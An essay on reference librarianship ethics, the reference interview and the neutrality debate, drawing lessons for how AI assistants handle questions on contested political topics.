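# What reference librarianship teaches about helping with research on contested political topics

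## What reference librarians do and the ethics codes they work under

Reference librarians help people find the information they are looking for. They work at a desk, by telephone, by email and in online chat, and the person with the question (the asker) is usually a stranger. In 1876 Samuel Green, whom librarians often call the father of the field, compared the librarian to a shopkeeper who hates to see anybody leave empty-handed. Some questions concern contested political topics, meaning conflicts, policies and public figures on which informed people divide along political lines, over values, facts or both. Librarians have been writing down how they intend to treat such questions for most of a century.

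People now ask assistants, the general-purpose AI systems that answer in conversation, many of the same questions they ask librarians. In both cases, a stranger asks in their own words, often without giving a reason, and depends on a better-equipped helper to choose which few facts or sources to present. The comparison has limits, but assistants are new to this work and can learn from librarians' ethics codes, surveys and long record of awkward cases.

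### From question to answer

The Reference and User Services Association (RUSA), a division of the American Library Association (ALA), defines reference as "providing assistance by using expertise in response to an information need" in *Definitions of Reference* (2021). Somebody must have the need now, so a workshop planned for expected demand doesn't count, and neither does a formal class. RUSA's *Reference Services*, a guide to keeping statistics on this work, also excludes telling someone when the building closes or how to work the printer.

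When a patron asks for "something on immigration", the librarian first holds a reference interview, a conversation to find out what the patron wants to know. RUSA's *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers* (2018) includes sample questions about what the patron has already found, what type of material they need, and whether it should be current or historical. The librarian then picks search terms, explains the search to the patron, and turns to guides, databases or colleagues for help. The librarian selects results that look authoritative, shows the patron how to get them and, if the library can't help, suggests who might. Some libraries emphasize teaching more. At LCC, a US college, librarians seat students at the computer and coach them through a search instead of running it while the student watches.

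Reference work takes judgement. *What's in a Name?* (Houston, 2016) quotes RUSA's previous definition, from 2008, in which staff "recommend, interpret, evaluate, and use" sources to help other people. The behaviour guidelines rule out a narrower kind of judgement. In their older wording, the librarian stays objective and keeps value judgements about the subject or the question out of the conversation. (RUSA's *Documents by Topic* lists a 2023 edition.) So a librarian can point out that a pamphlet has no named author and no references, but shouldn't add that its politics are repugnant. On a contested political topic, these two kinds of judgement can be hard to separate, since whatever shaped a librarian's politics may also have partly shaped their sense of which sources are sound.

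### Choosing books is a different job

A reference librarian may also choose the library's books, but under different conditions. Selectors buy for a whole community, with limited money and before anyone makes a particular request, and anyone can inspect the books on the shelf. The textbook chapter *Intellectual Freedom* describes how selection goes wrong: selectors buy what interests them personally, give in to administrators or large donors, or skip a title because it is controversial. People who want a book removed can file a formal challenge, which a board or committee hears. An answer at the reference desk goes to one person, and usually nobody else sees it, so others have little chance to challenge it.

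Luo, in *Ethical Issues in Reference*, asked US reference librarians about the ethical problems they met at work. One respondent wondered whether to keep a book claiming that vaccines cause autism, since scientists have disproved the claim but it is part of the history of autism research and many people still believe it. Another had a colleague with "extreme biases that s/he refuses to acknowledge", which showed in the sources the colleague gave people. A library can shelve better books beside the vaccine book, but people who rely on a biased librarian's selection may never learn what else is available, even if the collection is balanced.

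### What American librarians promise

The ALA's council adopted its Code of Ethics at the association's 1939 Midwinter Meeting and amended it in 1981, 1995, 2008 and 2021, according to the page of ALA's *Committee on Professional Ethics (COPE)*. *The Ethics of Librarianship*, an International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA) collection of papers from 17 countries, gives the date as 1938 and describes the Code as the first formal one in the field.

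The Code now has nine principles, and several apply directly to political questions. Librarians promise "accurate, unbiased, and courteous responses to all requests", including requests about ugly subjects or from unpleasant people. They also promise to resist censorship of library resources and to protect the confidentiality of what each person seeks, receives, consults or borrows. They distinguish their personal convictions from their professional duties, so that their beliefs don't interfere with anybody's access to information.

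Librarians can have convictions, but separating them from their duties requires holding them back, which can be difficult even on a private matter. One of Luo's respondents took a call from a new father who wanted his son circumcised, against his wife's wishes. The librarian stuck to facts about the practice and its history for ten or fifteen minutes, but the father was still torn, so the librarian told him about having a son circumcised and regretting it. The librarian thought the story had helped him but knew it broke the rule that "we are always just supposed to provide the facts".

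The ninth principle, which the ALA added on June 29, 2021, commits librarians to affirm the dignity and rights of every person, to "recognize and dismantle systemic and individual biases", to confront inequity and oppression, and to advance racial and social justice, in their communities as well as their libraries. Advocacy is one of the listed means. A librarian can read this as a promise about service. If some groups of askers get worse help than others, the library isn't giving unbiased responses to all requests and should fix that. But a librarian can also read it as a reason to favour one side when a question touches on oppression, which conflicts with the principle that librarians separate their personal convictions from their professional duties. Librarians also disagree about whether neutrality was ever possible. The ALA's policy manual page, *B.1 Core Values, Ethics, and Core Competencies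 (Old Number 40)*, still has the 2008 version of the Code, which contains only eight principles.

While the Code is a set of promises by individuals, ALA's *Library Bill of Rights* (1939, last amended in 2019) is a policy statement for libraries as institutions. Its Article II says libraries should offer material "presenting all points of view on current and historical issues". *Intellectual Freedom* reprints the full text, which also says they should not remove anything because of "partisan or doctrinal disapproval". No library can buy every point of view on everything, so "all" has to be an aim. That aim is workable for a collection because selectors can fill gaps over the years. It is much harder to know how a librarian with ten minutes and room for four or five sources should apply it. Yet the article covers "information" as well as books, and that surely includes an answer at the desk.

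### Neutrality in the international and British codes

Neither American document contains the word "neutrality", but IFLA (2012) describes librarians as "strictly committed to neutrality and an unbiased stance regarding collection, access and service" in the code it offers as a model to national associations. IFLA also recognises their right to free speech at work, provided it doesn't infringe neutrality towards users. It asserts, without argument, that neutrality leads to the most balanced collection and access achievable.

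The IFLA code requires strict neutrality in how librarians serve people, but not on every public question. It also calls on them to reject censorship by states and religious bodies and, where appropriate, to advocate changes in the law. A librarian could campaign against a censorship bill on IFLA's principles and would still owe the bill's supporters the same help as anyone else.

Members of Britain's Chartered Institute of Library and Information Professionals (CILIP) commit to seven principles, including "Impartiality and the avoidance of inappropriate bias". McMenemy (2023) reports in *Ethics And Values-Driven Advocacy and Libraries* that CILIP's explanatory notes define impartiality as unbiased, equal treatment of others, and inappropriate bias as value judgements that are "not suitable or proper in the circumstances". This implies that some value judgements are suitable, and the librarian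 has to work out which. CILIP's wording is probably closer than IFLA's formula to what happens at a reference desk, but it gives an asker who suspects bias a less definite standard to hold the librarian to.

CILIP leaves much less to discretion on access. CILIP (2019) holds that only the law should restrict access, and that libraries shouldn't exclude lawful material on political, moral or religious grounds. McMenemy sees a problem with this, since lawful material can still offend particular groups, and CILIP members also commit themselves to equality and diversity. The problem is old. In 1978 CILIP's predecessor, the Library Association, asked librarians to provide "reasonable access to a representative range of published material", a more modest target than providing all points of view.

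IFLA's strict wording still has support. Price (2025), in *Now Available*, shares the federation's summary of a survey of almost 700 library workers from around the world. They strongly agreed that the code's themes, including neutrality, still matter, though they could still disagree about what those themes require. Canada's library federation adopted IFLA's text as its own code in 2018. IFLA is reviewing that text in 2026 and 2027, according to CFLA-FCAB's *August Policy News* (2026), so the strict wording may change.

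### Promises without penalties

The ALA doesn't punish American librarians who break the Code. It doesn't license librarians, so the most it could do is expel a member or issue a reprimand. The ALA says it does neither because it doesn't have the money to investigate accusations or to protect a panel of judges from lawsuits. It also says that losing membership might damage a career, so US antitrust law requires good cause or due process, with a hearing, a lawyer and an appeal.

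It did once try something of the kind for the Library Bill of Rights. A 1969 programme investigated three complaints and found that disputes about intellectual freedom also raised questions of tenure, academic status and much else. Successor committees followed in 1971 and 1990, and the last of them stopped work in September 1992 for lack of funds. The Code of Ethics was never explicitly part of their business. (The ALA's ethics committee approved a revised explanation of all this in September 2024, according to ALA's *Committee on Professional Ethics Committee Report* (2025).)

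If a library adopts the Code as local policy, the employer can enforce it. Many states also have laws on the confidentiality of library records, so a librarian who breaches confidentiality may end up in court. The preamble states that the Code's principles "cannot and do not dictate conduct to cover particular situations". For that reason, Adele Barsh and Amy Lisewski, two researchers whom Luo cites, class the Code as primarily aspirational. IFLA doesn't expect full compliance with its own code either. In Britain, The Library Association's *Code of Professional Conduct* went further. It was a point of reference in disciplinary proceedings, and anyone could bring a complaint under it, member or not.

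Luo's survey, first presented at a conference in 2014, is a rare attempt to find out how much an aspirational code affects the daily work of reference staff. Luo sent an online questionnaire to three professional email lists and received 212 valid responses. Almost 64% of respondents said they were moderately or very familiar with the ALA Code, but only about a quarter reported applying it when they dealt with an ethical problem. Most asked a supervisor or colleague, and some mentioned conscience, gut feeling or common sense. Only 38.1% said their institution had its own ethics policy, while 26.8% said it had none and 35.1% weren't sure.

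These figures can't be generalized to all American librarians, because the sample wasn't random and 80% of respondents worked in academic libraries. Only 16.9% worked in public libraries, where strangers are perhaps more likely to bring political questions. People who subscribe to professional lists and volunteer for a survey on ethics probably know the Code better than their colleagues do. The survey also predates the ninth principle. Librarians who absorbed the Code in training may follow it daily without thinking of it as "applying the Code", so the low figure for use doesn't mean that three quarters ignore it. It does suggest that librarians mostly turn to colleagues when they are stuck.

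### "Help me research who is to blame for this war"

Suppose someone at the desk asks the question in those words. The librarian owes them a courteous and unbiased response, even though the question assumes that somebody is to blame and the person may already have a culprit in mind. If the library's board doesn't want to stock publications from one of the governments at war, the librarian has promised to resist. If the person mentions a brother in one of the armies, the librarian must keep that confidential. A librarian who marched against the war last weekend shouldn't let that influence the choice of sources.

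These promises are compatible so far, but they start to conflict when the librarian looks at the available sources. Each government has its own account of how the war began, and some of these accounts may contain false claims. Article II is a reason to include these accounts anyway. The promise of accuracy is a reason to warn the asker which claims the evidence contradicts, but an asker who believes those claims may hear the warning as the kind of value judgement that a reference librarian is supposed to avoid.

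The ninth principle's commitment to confront oppression could justify a different approach. A librarian who sees the war as an act of oppression could cite it to put the victims' accounts at the top of the list, and a colleague who sympathises with the other side could cite it to put different victims' accounts there. IFLA's strict neutrality would rule out both choices. Under CILIP's wording, the two would have to argue about whose bias was inappropriate.

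The asker wants to know who is to blame for the war, and the Code promises them "the highest level of service". A librarian would usually offer histories, documents and statements from each side, help the asker judge them, and leave the verdict to the asker. Some askers will feel poorly served. One of Luo's respondents refuses to interpret legal or medical material because it lies outside the respondent's expertise, and most librarians could say the same about the causes of a war. A librarian with a doctorate in the region's history couldn't give that reason, and would have to rely on the separation of personal convictions from professional duties and decide whether a conclusion reached through years of study counts as a personal conviction.

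## Finding out what the asker wants to know

Someone who asks who is to blame for a war might have a school essay due, an argument with an uncle to settle, or a cousin in the army. Different sources would be useful in each case, so librarians use the reference interview to find out which situation the person is in. They have written about how to conduct these interviews since at least the 1940s, but have produced more theory than evidence on how well they work.

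### The steps of the interview

Le Moyne College's *Library Services Student Assistant Guide* gives a typical set of steps. The student at the desk paraphrases the question, asks open questions, clarifies, verifies, collects any details still missing, and follows up before the patron leaves. Not every question needs every step. To paraphrase, the student repeats the patron's own words and adds nothing.

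An open question, such as "How are you hoping to use this information?", leaves the answer up to the asker, while a closed one, such as "Do you want the Trenton or Washington representatives?", offers a choice of answers. Both examples come from library chat services and appear in *Are We Getting Warmer?* (Radford and Connaway, 2007). The closed question works well for someone in New Jersey who wants to know who represents them, because there are only two likely answers.

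The librarian verifies the request just before searching. In an example from the Association of Research Libraries' *SPEC Kit 296*, the librarian checks that the patron wants articles Eleanor Roosevelt wrote for the *United Mine Workers Journal* during the Great Depression. If the patron wanted articles about her, they can say so before anyone spends ten minutes on the wrong search. After the search, the librarian asks something like "Does this completely answer your question?"

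RUSA wrote most of these steps into the 2023 edition of its behaviour guidelines. A Chinese-language library blog reproduces the English text in *RUSA 參考與資訊服務提供者行為指南 2023年更新版* (2024). Staff should engage with people "on their own terms and without assumptions", use "a system of open and closed questions", and restate the person's question and ask them to confirm it. While searching, staff should explain why they chose their sources and search terms, and at the end they should confirm that they have met the person's need.

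The most relevant behaviour for political questions is 3.8, "Avoids expressing judgment, especially for controversial or sensitive topics." The older wording also required objectivity. RUSA now asks only that librarians not express judgement, and separately asks them to reflect on their "implicit biases" and how these might affect the interaction. This seems more realistic, since librarians can control what they say more easily than what they think. The 2023 guidelines also include helping people assess information for accuracy, authority and bias.

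RUSA also explains why people rarely open with the question they most want answered. They may ask what they think a library worker can answer, what they feel comfortable asking a stranger, or what they can put into words at that moment. All three reasons could apply to someone asking about an armed movement in their home country.

### Taylor's four levels of need

RUSA's explanation resembles one from 1968 that librarians still cite. Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* distinguishes four levels that a question passes through on its way to the reference desk. Suppose a citizen has doubts about the sanctions their government has imposed on another country.

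At first the citizen may feel only a vague dissatisfaction when sanctions come up on the news. Taylor calls this the visceral need, and it isn't yet a question. The next stage is the conscious need, which the citizen could describe to a friend, probably in a rambling way, as something about whether the sanctions hurt the wrong people. The formalized need states the doubt clearly, as in "Have the sanctions made it harder for ordinary people to get medicine?" But at the desk, the citizen asks, "Do you have any books on sanctions?" This is the compromised need, a question that the asker has reshaped to fit what they expect the library to hold.

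A librarian who answers the compromised question will point to a shelf of books on diplomacy. Taylor wants the librarian to work backwards with the asker to the formalized need, and if possible to the conscious one, before translating it into a search. He treats a question as a description of an area of doubt, which the asker may revise as answers come in, rather than as a command to fetch a specific item that the asker has already decided will do.

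The librarians whom Taylor interviewed gave plenty of examples of first questions that weren't the real ones. One client asked for a copy of the magazine *Aviation Week* but needed material for a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. Another wanted to verify that a certain place existed, and the conversation led to a search on rat repellents. One librarian advised colleagues to be "eternally suspicious" of the first question. On a contested political topic, a librarian has to be careful not to become suspicious of the person asking.

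People also compromise their questions when they search alone. Taylor asked about twenty Lehigh University undergraduates to record their own searches. One wanted to know how an amplifier in a particular computer worked, ran out of sources, and settled for learning how such amplifiers work in general. Nordlie later compared logs of online searches with conversations between users and librarians. In both, people started with queries too general for what they wanted, but the searches with a librarian succeeded far more often. Some of that advantage presumably came from the librarians' knowledge of the sources, so the comparison can't show how much the questions contributed.

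### The five filters, and the trouble with motive

Taylor's interviewees described five types of information they tried to get from a client, which Taylor calls filters. They wanted to know the subject and its limits, the client's objective and motivation, and the client's personal background, including what the client already knew. They had to work out how the request related to the way the library organised its files. They also needed to know what kind of answer the client would accept, because someone who needs a figure in thirty minutes can't use a reading list.

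Taylor considers motive "probably the most critical" of the five. People who can't define what they want can often explain why they need it, and the explanation may narrow the subject or change the request altogether. Most of the interviewees felt strongly about this, and one said that without the "why" you can never be sure what the person really wants.

This evidence has a serious limitation for anyone who serves the public. Taylor interviewed only special librarians and information specialists, who typically work for a company, laboratory or other organisation. He chose them partly because their clients were motivated, critical people with an idea of what answer they would accept. The librarians knew most of these clients, who were mainly professionals, and one said, "we get to know our clientele personally". When a company librarian asks an engineer "What's this for?", the engineer will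 talk about a project that both of them are paid to advance. But a stranger who is asked the same question after requesting a separatist party's manifesto at a public library may reasonably wonder who else will learn the answer.

So Taylor may be right that motive is the most useful thing to know, even at a public desk, but the interviews don't show that a librarian there can learn it by asking. Quantitative data on these conversations did not exist, and Taylor wrote that each filter still needed data and testing.

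Sometimes the person asking doesn't know the motive either. Taylor's librarians complained about senior researchers who came as messengers for a vice president and couldn't explain the request. Radford and Connaway use Melissa Gross's term "imposed query" for a question that one person comes up with and another brings to the library. School assignments are the obvious case. A teenager who asks for "reasons the invasion was justified" may be following a teacher's instructions, so inferring the teenager's politics from the wording would be a mistake.

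### Neutral questioning

*Neutral questioning* (Dervin and Dewdney, 1986) offers a way to learn what Taylor's librarians wanted to know without guessing. The method comes from Dervin's "sense-making" approach, which holds that people look for information when something in their life has stopped making sense and they need to get past it. The librarian therefore asks about the situation that produced the question, the gap in the person's understanding, and the use they hope to make of the answer.

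When someone asks about a disputed border, the librarian might ask "What have you been reading that brought this up?" to learn about the situation, "What's still unclear to you?" to find the gap in their understanding, and "What would you like to be able to do with this?" to learn the intended use. The librarian probably won't need all three questions. Someone who says they have to give a talk to a church group on Thursday, for example, has already described the situation and the use.

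Neutral questions aren't simply open questions. "What do you think of the occupation?" is open, and a librarian should never ask it, because it invites the asker to declare a side and has already named the dispute in one side's terms. "Are you writing a paper?" is harmless but closed, and a guess. If the guess is wrong the librarian has learned almost nothing. A neutral question leaves the asker free to answer in their own words but keeps the conversation on what would help. ("Neutral" here describes the form of the question. Whether a librarian can or should be politically neutral is a separate dispute.)

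Dervin and Dewdney argue that interviews are most successful when the librarian learns the situation behind the query and how the asker intends to use the answer. Their framework grew out of thirteen years of research and its logic is persuasive, but that isn't the same as a trial comparing librarians who use the method with those who don't. The case for using it on political topics is mostly that it avoids harm, because a librarian who asks only about the asker's situation, what they need to understand and how they'll use the answer has few chances to let an opinion slip.

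### What goes wrong with "Why do you want this?"

Trainers often tell librarians not to ask "Why do you want this information?", even though the asker's motive matters so much. Dewdney and Michell (1997), in *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview*, explain this advice with speech act theory, the study in linguistics and philosophy of what people do when they say things. The same "why" question can perform different acts. The librarian may mean "tell me more, so that I can search better", while the asker may hear "justify yourself" or "that's an odd thing to want".

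A blogger's summary of the article, *Real Questions, Real Needs* (2005), mentions "None of your business" as a possible reply. An asker who says this isn't being unreasonable, because they can't tell what the librarian intends by asking, and people in authority often ask "why" when they are deciding whether to allow something. The problem is likely to be worse on a political topic. The asker may come from a country where interest in the opposition could get them arrested, or may be tired of arguing about the topic.

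One of the two repairs Dewdney and Michell suggest is contextualization, which means giving the reason for a question along with the question. A librarian might say, "There's a lot on this, from two-page summaries to court records. If you tell me what it's for, I can pick the right sort." This is much harder to mistake for a challenge than the question alone. Radford and Connaway found a prepared message in library chats that also does this. The librarian asks whether the request is for a school assignment and, if so, for what grade, and explains that this is to avoid sending something too difficult or too easy.

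The other fix is to replace "why" with a neutral question, which works better for some of the three topics than for others. "What have you found so far?" rarely offends anyone. "How are you hoping to use this?" is closer to the original "why", and an asker who wants material on a militant group's finances could hear it as an accusation. A librarian who needs to know the use then should probably also give a reason for asking and let the asker decline. Requiring an answer before giving any help is a test of purpose, and it raises problems that better phrasing can't solve.

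### "Why is President X a dictator?"

Suppose someone asks a library's chat service, "Why is X a dictator?", about a leader whom many people admire and many others fear. A librarian who begins the reply with "Because..." accepts the assumption that X is a dictator. Beginning with "Actually, X won an election" starts an argument with someone who may not hold that view, since people often type a phrase they have just heard.

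Paraphrasing is awkward here too. If the librarian writes back "So you want to know why President X is a dictator", the librarian seems to agree. "So you want to know why some people call President X a dictator" is more careful, but it adds something the asker didn't say, and the asker may take it as a correction. It also settles on one meaning too early, because the asker could have any of at least three quite different needs.

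The asker may have heard colleagues use the word and want to know whether it's fair. They may be a student whose essay title is that exact question. Or they may have lived under X, have no doubt that the word fits, and want to understand how X took control of the courts and the army.

A closed question such as "Do you want arguments for or against?" would serve the student well enough, but not the person who wants the history. "Why do you think X is a dictator?" is worse, because the asker would have to defend a belief they may not hold. A better question is "What have you come across about X so far, and what would you still like to know?" The first person will mention the colleagues, the student will mention the essay, and the emigrant will probably say something about the courts. The librarian can learn this without accepting or disputing the premise, or asking about anyone's politics.

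Someone who wants to know whether it is fair to call X a dictator first needs a definition. A common one is a ruler whom no court, legislature or election can effectively check or remove. The librarian can then find evidence on each part: how recent elections were run, whether judges have ruled against the president and kept their jobs, and what happened to critical newspapers. X's defenders will have replies to some of this, and the asker needs those too. If the evidence points strongly one way, the sources should reflect that.

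The student needs sources to cite, at the right level and before the deadline. The essay title calls for a case that X is a dictator, so most of the sources will support that case, but a good essay also has to address the best objections, and the librarian can suggest a source for those. The librarian can also check what the teacher asked for, because some teachers set a loaded title to get students to challenge it.

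The emigrant needs a history of how X gained power: the emergency laws, the appointments, and which generals went along. A long discussion of whether X is "really" a dictator would waste their time and might well insult them. If serious historians dispute the label, one sentence is enough to mention that.

The three answers differ in emphasis, length and level, but the facts in them should be the same. If international observers judged the last election fair, the emigrant should be able to find that out. If the president jailed the main opponent, the answer should include that even for someone who hopes the accusation is false. The interview is meant to find out what people need to know, and a librarian who uses it to find out what they would like to hear does harm.

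### How often librarians ask

Librarians don't always follow their own advice. In the Library Visit Study, a long-running Canadian project, library science students took real questions to libraries and reported on how staff treated them. *Dissatisfaction in Chat Reference Users*, a later study from Ontario, cites the project's finding that 80% of virtual reference exchanges had no reference interview and 70% had no follow-up question.

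The same article cites a higher count from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who found open clarifying questions in 17% of chats and closed ones in 46%. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since "Do you mean the journal or the book?" is a clarifying question but hardly an interview. Even in the higher count, librarians asked open questions far less often than closed ones, and somebody with a half-formed political question probably needs the reverse.

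At Texas A&M University, staff restated the question and asked for confirmation in only 10% of chats, yet 82% of the transcripts contained signs that the user was satisfied. Most of those questions may have been simple, but people can also be satisfied with an answer to the wrong question, particularly if they don't know enough about the subject to notice.

### How often librarians are right

The best-known figure for the accuracy of reference answers is the "55 percent rule", which Peter Hernon and Charles McClure published in 1986. Tewell (2010), in *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected*, describes their unobtrusive test, in which graduate students posed as ordinary askers and recorded how staff served them. The students put 15 prepared questions to staff at each of 26 American public and academic libraries, all of which received US government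 publications and so should have held the answers.

Staff answered 241 of the 390 questions correctly, or 62%. Specialists in government documents got 65% right, and general reference librarians got 59%. Hernon and McClure derived the 55% figure from both this study and earlier unobtrusive tests, in which accuracy ranged from 50% to 62%.

Staff gave wrong information in 64% of the inaccurate answers, said they didn't know in 20%, and said the library had no source that would help in 15%. They referred the asker elsewhere in only 17% of all exchanges. The average time from question to outcome was three to five minutes, whatever the question. Hernon and McClure asked whether libraries should keep spending so much on the service or put more effort into improving it.

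The rule is weaker evidence about political questions than its fame suggests. Every test question was factual or bibliographic, with a right answer that the researchers knew in advance. The questions all drew on government documents, which many general librarians seldom use. Because the researchers had written the questions beforehand, the askers had no visceral or conscious need for a librarian to uncover. A librarian could score 100% on this test and be hopeless with the person asking about President X, or score badly and help that person well, although anyone who gets simple facts wrong 40% of the time is unlikely to do well on the causes of a war.

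Later figures for factual questions are better. Radford and Connaway's *Not Dead Yet!* compared 850 library chats from 2004 to 2006 with 560 chat and instant-messaging sessions from 2010. According to a summary by AskAway, a chat reference service in British Columbia, accuracy on factual questions rose significantly, to about 90%, and these made up about 30% of all questions. The 90% can't be compared directly with the earlier 55%, because the earlier study planted difficult documents questions at the desk, while the later one checked answers to questions that real people asked online, when librarians had the web to search.

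### What a clarifying question costs

Clarifying questions can annoy people. *Dissatisfaction in Chat Reference Users* examines 473 chats from a service shared by Ontario's universities, 217 of which ended with a neutral or dissatisfied response in the exit survey. The odds of such a response were about twice as high in chats where the operator had asked a clarifying question (coefficient 0.679), after accounting for the other staff behaviours tested.

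The study can't show that the questions caused the dissatisfaction, so the result isn't clear evidence against the reference interview. Operators presumably ask more questions when a request is confusing or difficult, and difficult requests are more likely to end badly whatever anyone asks. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't control for possible confounders. Some of the unhappy users complained that the operator hadn't understood them, which better clarifying questions might have prevented. The researchers suspect that people want to be understood without typing out long explanations, but they still conclude that clarifying questions are necessary.

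Nilsen, who reported the virtual results of the Library Visit Study, found the opposite, that users were dissatisfied when staff skipped the interview. Those users were library science students, who know what a reference interview is and might rate a librarian lower for skipping it. In the Carnegie Mellon chats, users who got clarifying questions were almost always positive about them. On balance, asking one relevant question probably does little harm, but there is no reason to think the same is true of a fourth or fifth.

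### When to answer at once

Some questions need no interview. Radford and Connaway quote a user who couldn't find a court form called a Writ of Execution, and the librarian gave its number and a link. Somebody who wants the date of a coup, the text of a speech or the result of a referendum should get an equally direct answer, even if the subject is contentious. Asking "What's your interest in the coup?" makes a simple request feel risky, and the librarian doesn't need to know the reason to find the date.

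Asking first is also a poor choice when the asker is short of time, when they are asking for someone else and can't explain the question, or when one short answer would cover all the likely needs. An asker who has already explained the situation shouldn't have to do it again. If the asker has reason to be afraid, a question about purpose may end the conversation, so it is better to offer a range of material and let the asker choose.

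Taylor found librarians using a middle course in the 1960s. When the subject was still unclear after some discussion, a librarian could make a brief search and then ask, "Is this what you mean?" People often find it easier to say what is wrong with a result than to describe the right one in advance. They may also realize from the result that they want something else.

Assistants are well placed to do this. Taylor thought it "obviously impossible" at the time for a machine to duplicate the whole negotiation, and mentioned the "glittering but distant potential of artificial intelligence". An assistant can now hold the conversation, and it can also produce a first answer in seconds. A librarian who guesses wrong may waste ten minutes of two people's time on a search, so it makes sense to ask first. An assistant has less reason to ask before a short reply, because a wrong guess loses the asker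 perhaps a minute of reading. It has more reason to ask before a long task, such as a full briefing on a civil war.

So for the question about President X, an assistant should usually answer briefly, then ask what more the person wants. It could explain in a few sentences what the accusation is based on, how X's supporters respond, and how X came to hold so much power. It could then offer more on the evidence, the history or sources for an essay. This gives each of the three askers something useful straight away, without their having to explain themselves.

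The danger is that the assistant guesses wrong and the asker can't tell. Suppose the assistant takes the question as a request for the case against X and writes a fluent one. The student may be content, but the person who wanted to know if the word was fair has received one side's argument and may take it for the whole answer. When a librarian hands over a book called *The Case Against President X*, the title shows that the book argues one side. An assistant's answer has no such label, so the assistant should say how it has read the question, in a phrase such as "if you're asking what critics base this on".

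Assistants can sometimes also use what the asker said earlier in the conversation. If the asker mentioned an essay two messages ago, the assistant should use that and not ask again. But a complaint about taxes isn't reliable evidence of what they want to know about President X. RUSA's "without assumptions" is a good rule here. When the asker's earlier remarks would change which facts the assistant includes, and not just the length or level of the answer, the assistant should ask one neutral question instead of guessing.

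## What neutrality means and whether it can be defended

A librarian can handle the question about President X without bias and still work in a library that stocks only books by the president's admirers. Whether that library is neutral depends on what "neutral" means. In 2018 the ALA held a public debate on the question "Are libraries neutral?" *Libraries and the Contested Terrain of Neutrality* (2022), a post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, argues that the question caused much of the disagreement because nobody had first asked what libraries were supposed to be neutral about, so the speakers were often answering different questions.

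### Neutral about what?

Service neutrality means giving everyone who asks the same quality of help, without commenting on the question or the person. Coverage neutrality means making the significant points of view on a subject available. Institutional neutrality means that the library, or the company behind an assistant, takes no public position on political disputes. A library can meet any one of these standards while violating another.

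A library might serve emigrants from two countries at war. If its librarians are equally patient with both communities, but every history of the conflict on the shelves comes from one country's publishers because the library's usual supplier carries no others, it has service neutrality without coverage neutrality. If it then bought the missing histories but hired a librarian who spent twenty minutes on one community's questions and only pointed the other to the catalogue, its coverage would be neutral but its service would not.

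If that librarian leaves and the board hangs the invaded country's flag over the entrance, the library has given up institutional neutrality, though everyone still gets good help and has a full collection to use. A board can also do the reverse, saying nothing publicly about the war while telling staff to cancel one side's newspapers.

The flag may still affect the service. An emigrant from the other country might see it, expect hostile staff and leave. A library would have to find out how often that happens, because it can't tell from the flag alone.

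The same distinctions apply to companies that make assistants. A company can campaign against a law while its assistant explains the case for it fairly, and a company that never comments on politics can release an assistant that gives one party's voters worse answers.

### Berninghausen and the social responsibility movement

American librarians fought over neutrality in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and many of their arguments are still used. Samek's *The Library Bill of Rights in the 1960s* (1996) recounts the dispute, drawing partly on the movement's own archives.

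Until 1967, the Library Bill of Rights protected only material of "sound, factual authority" from removal on partisan grounds. A Catholic librarian in Belleville, Illinois, had excluded a Protestant document because it supposedly lacked that authority. The ALA deleted the phrase that year and extended the protection to all library materials.

The next year, library students and young librarians at the ALA's conference in Kansas City lobbied for a group on the social responsibilities of libraries. It became the Social Responsibilities Round Table (SRRT). In June 1969, 180 people met in Washington to plan that year's conference, where they demanded that the profession take a stand on race, war and inequality. An ALA subcommittee then proposed to define the association's social responsibility by what librarians could do "to ameliorate or even solve the many critical problems of society". Its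 parent committee replaced this proposal with one for an office to serve disadvantaged people.

David Berninghausen, who directed Minnesota's library school and had chaired the ALA's Intellectual Freedom Committee, objected even to that. In a 1972 article in *Library Journal*, he argued that social responsibility conflicted with the Library Bill of Rights. He had seen the right threaten the freedom to read in the McCarthy years, and he thought the new left was now threatening it too. He warned that the social responsibility movement would lead the ALA to take "partisan positions on substantive issues unrelated to librarianship" and eventually to decide which books libraries could include and which they should ban.

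*Library Journal* printed responses to David Berninghausen in 1973. Patricia Schuman of Brooklyn College wrote, "You frighten me, David Berninghausen," and accused him of treating intellectual freedom as incompatible with every other ethic. Clara Jones, the director of Detroit Public Library, saw the Library Bill of Rights as "the civil rights document of the profession". E.J. Josey of the New York State Library, a Black man who had grown up in the South, wrote, "I have experienced this kind of intellectual freedom and I reject it".

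The activists also had a practical complaint, which was that libraries hadn't been buying the publications of protest movements. When Berninghausen said librarians should select "from all producers, from the whole world of publishing media", Schuman asked where he had been while this was happening. SRRT had started a directory, *Alternatives in Print*, to help librarians find these publications. SRRT members said they wanted to add the underground press without throwing out the traditional press, and that this had "created access where it did not exist".

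Much of the quarrel was about different kinds of neutrality. The activists were demanding coverage neutrality for the underground press, and Berninghausen's own principle supported them. He was mainly defending institutional neutrality, which they did want to give up. SRRT eventually argued that the Library Bill of Rights didn't bind the ALA, because the ALA was an association and not a library. Samek calls this a last-ditch effort, but the distinction was reasonable, since an association can condemn a war while its members' libraries stock books by the war's supporters.

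Berninghausen's prediction that one would lead to the other was barely tested, because the ALA mostly avoided the positions SRRT wanted. Samek's account mentions no book that a library dropped because of SRRT's campaigns, but Samek clearly sympathises with the movement.

The activists lost partly because of tax law. Berninghausen argued that the ALA, as a tax-exempt educational association, couldn't legally support or oppose positions outside its professional interests, though he admitted that it is "sometimes difficult to draw the line sharply". Robert Wedgeworth, the ALA's executive director and an SRRT supporter, thought library issues were harder to separate from other issues than Berninghausen implied. But in 1974 the ALA's lawyer told its council that the tax authorities were concerned about "certain activities" of some of its units. Samek concludes that fear of social, financial and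 legal consequences ended the debate, though some librarians may simply have agreed with Berninghausen.

SRRT also never said exactly what it wanted from an individual library. Rosemary Ruhig Du Mont raised this problem in *Ethics and the Dissemination of Information*, a journal issue that Hauptman (1991) edited. She describes a scale of responsibility that widens from the collection to employees, then users, and finally society. Supporters of the widest responsibility hadn't explained which social problems a library should tackle, how much of its budget to spend on them, or how to tell whether it had succeeded. In her view, they also hadn't produced a generally accepted moral principle that would oblige librarians to work for social change.

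### The debate since 2018

ALA (2017) announced the debate with three questions: "Are Libraries Neutral? Have They Ever Been? Should They Be?" These can have different answers. For example, someone could think that libraries have always favoured the respectable and should therefore become more neutral. *Are Libraries Neutral?* (2018), published in ALA's magazine *American Libraries*, reports that two speakers argued for neutrality, two argued against it and four responded.

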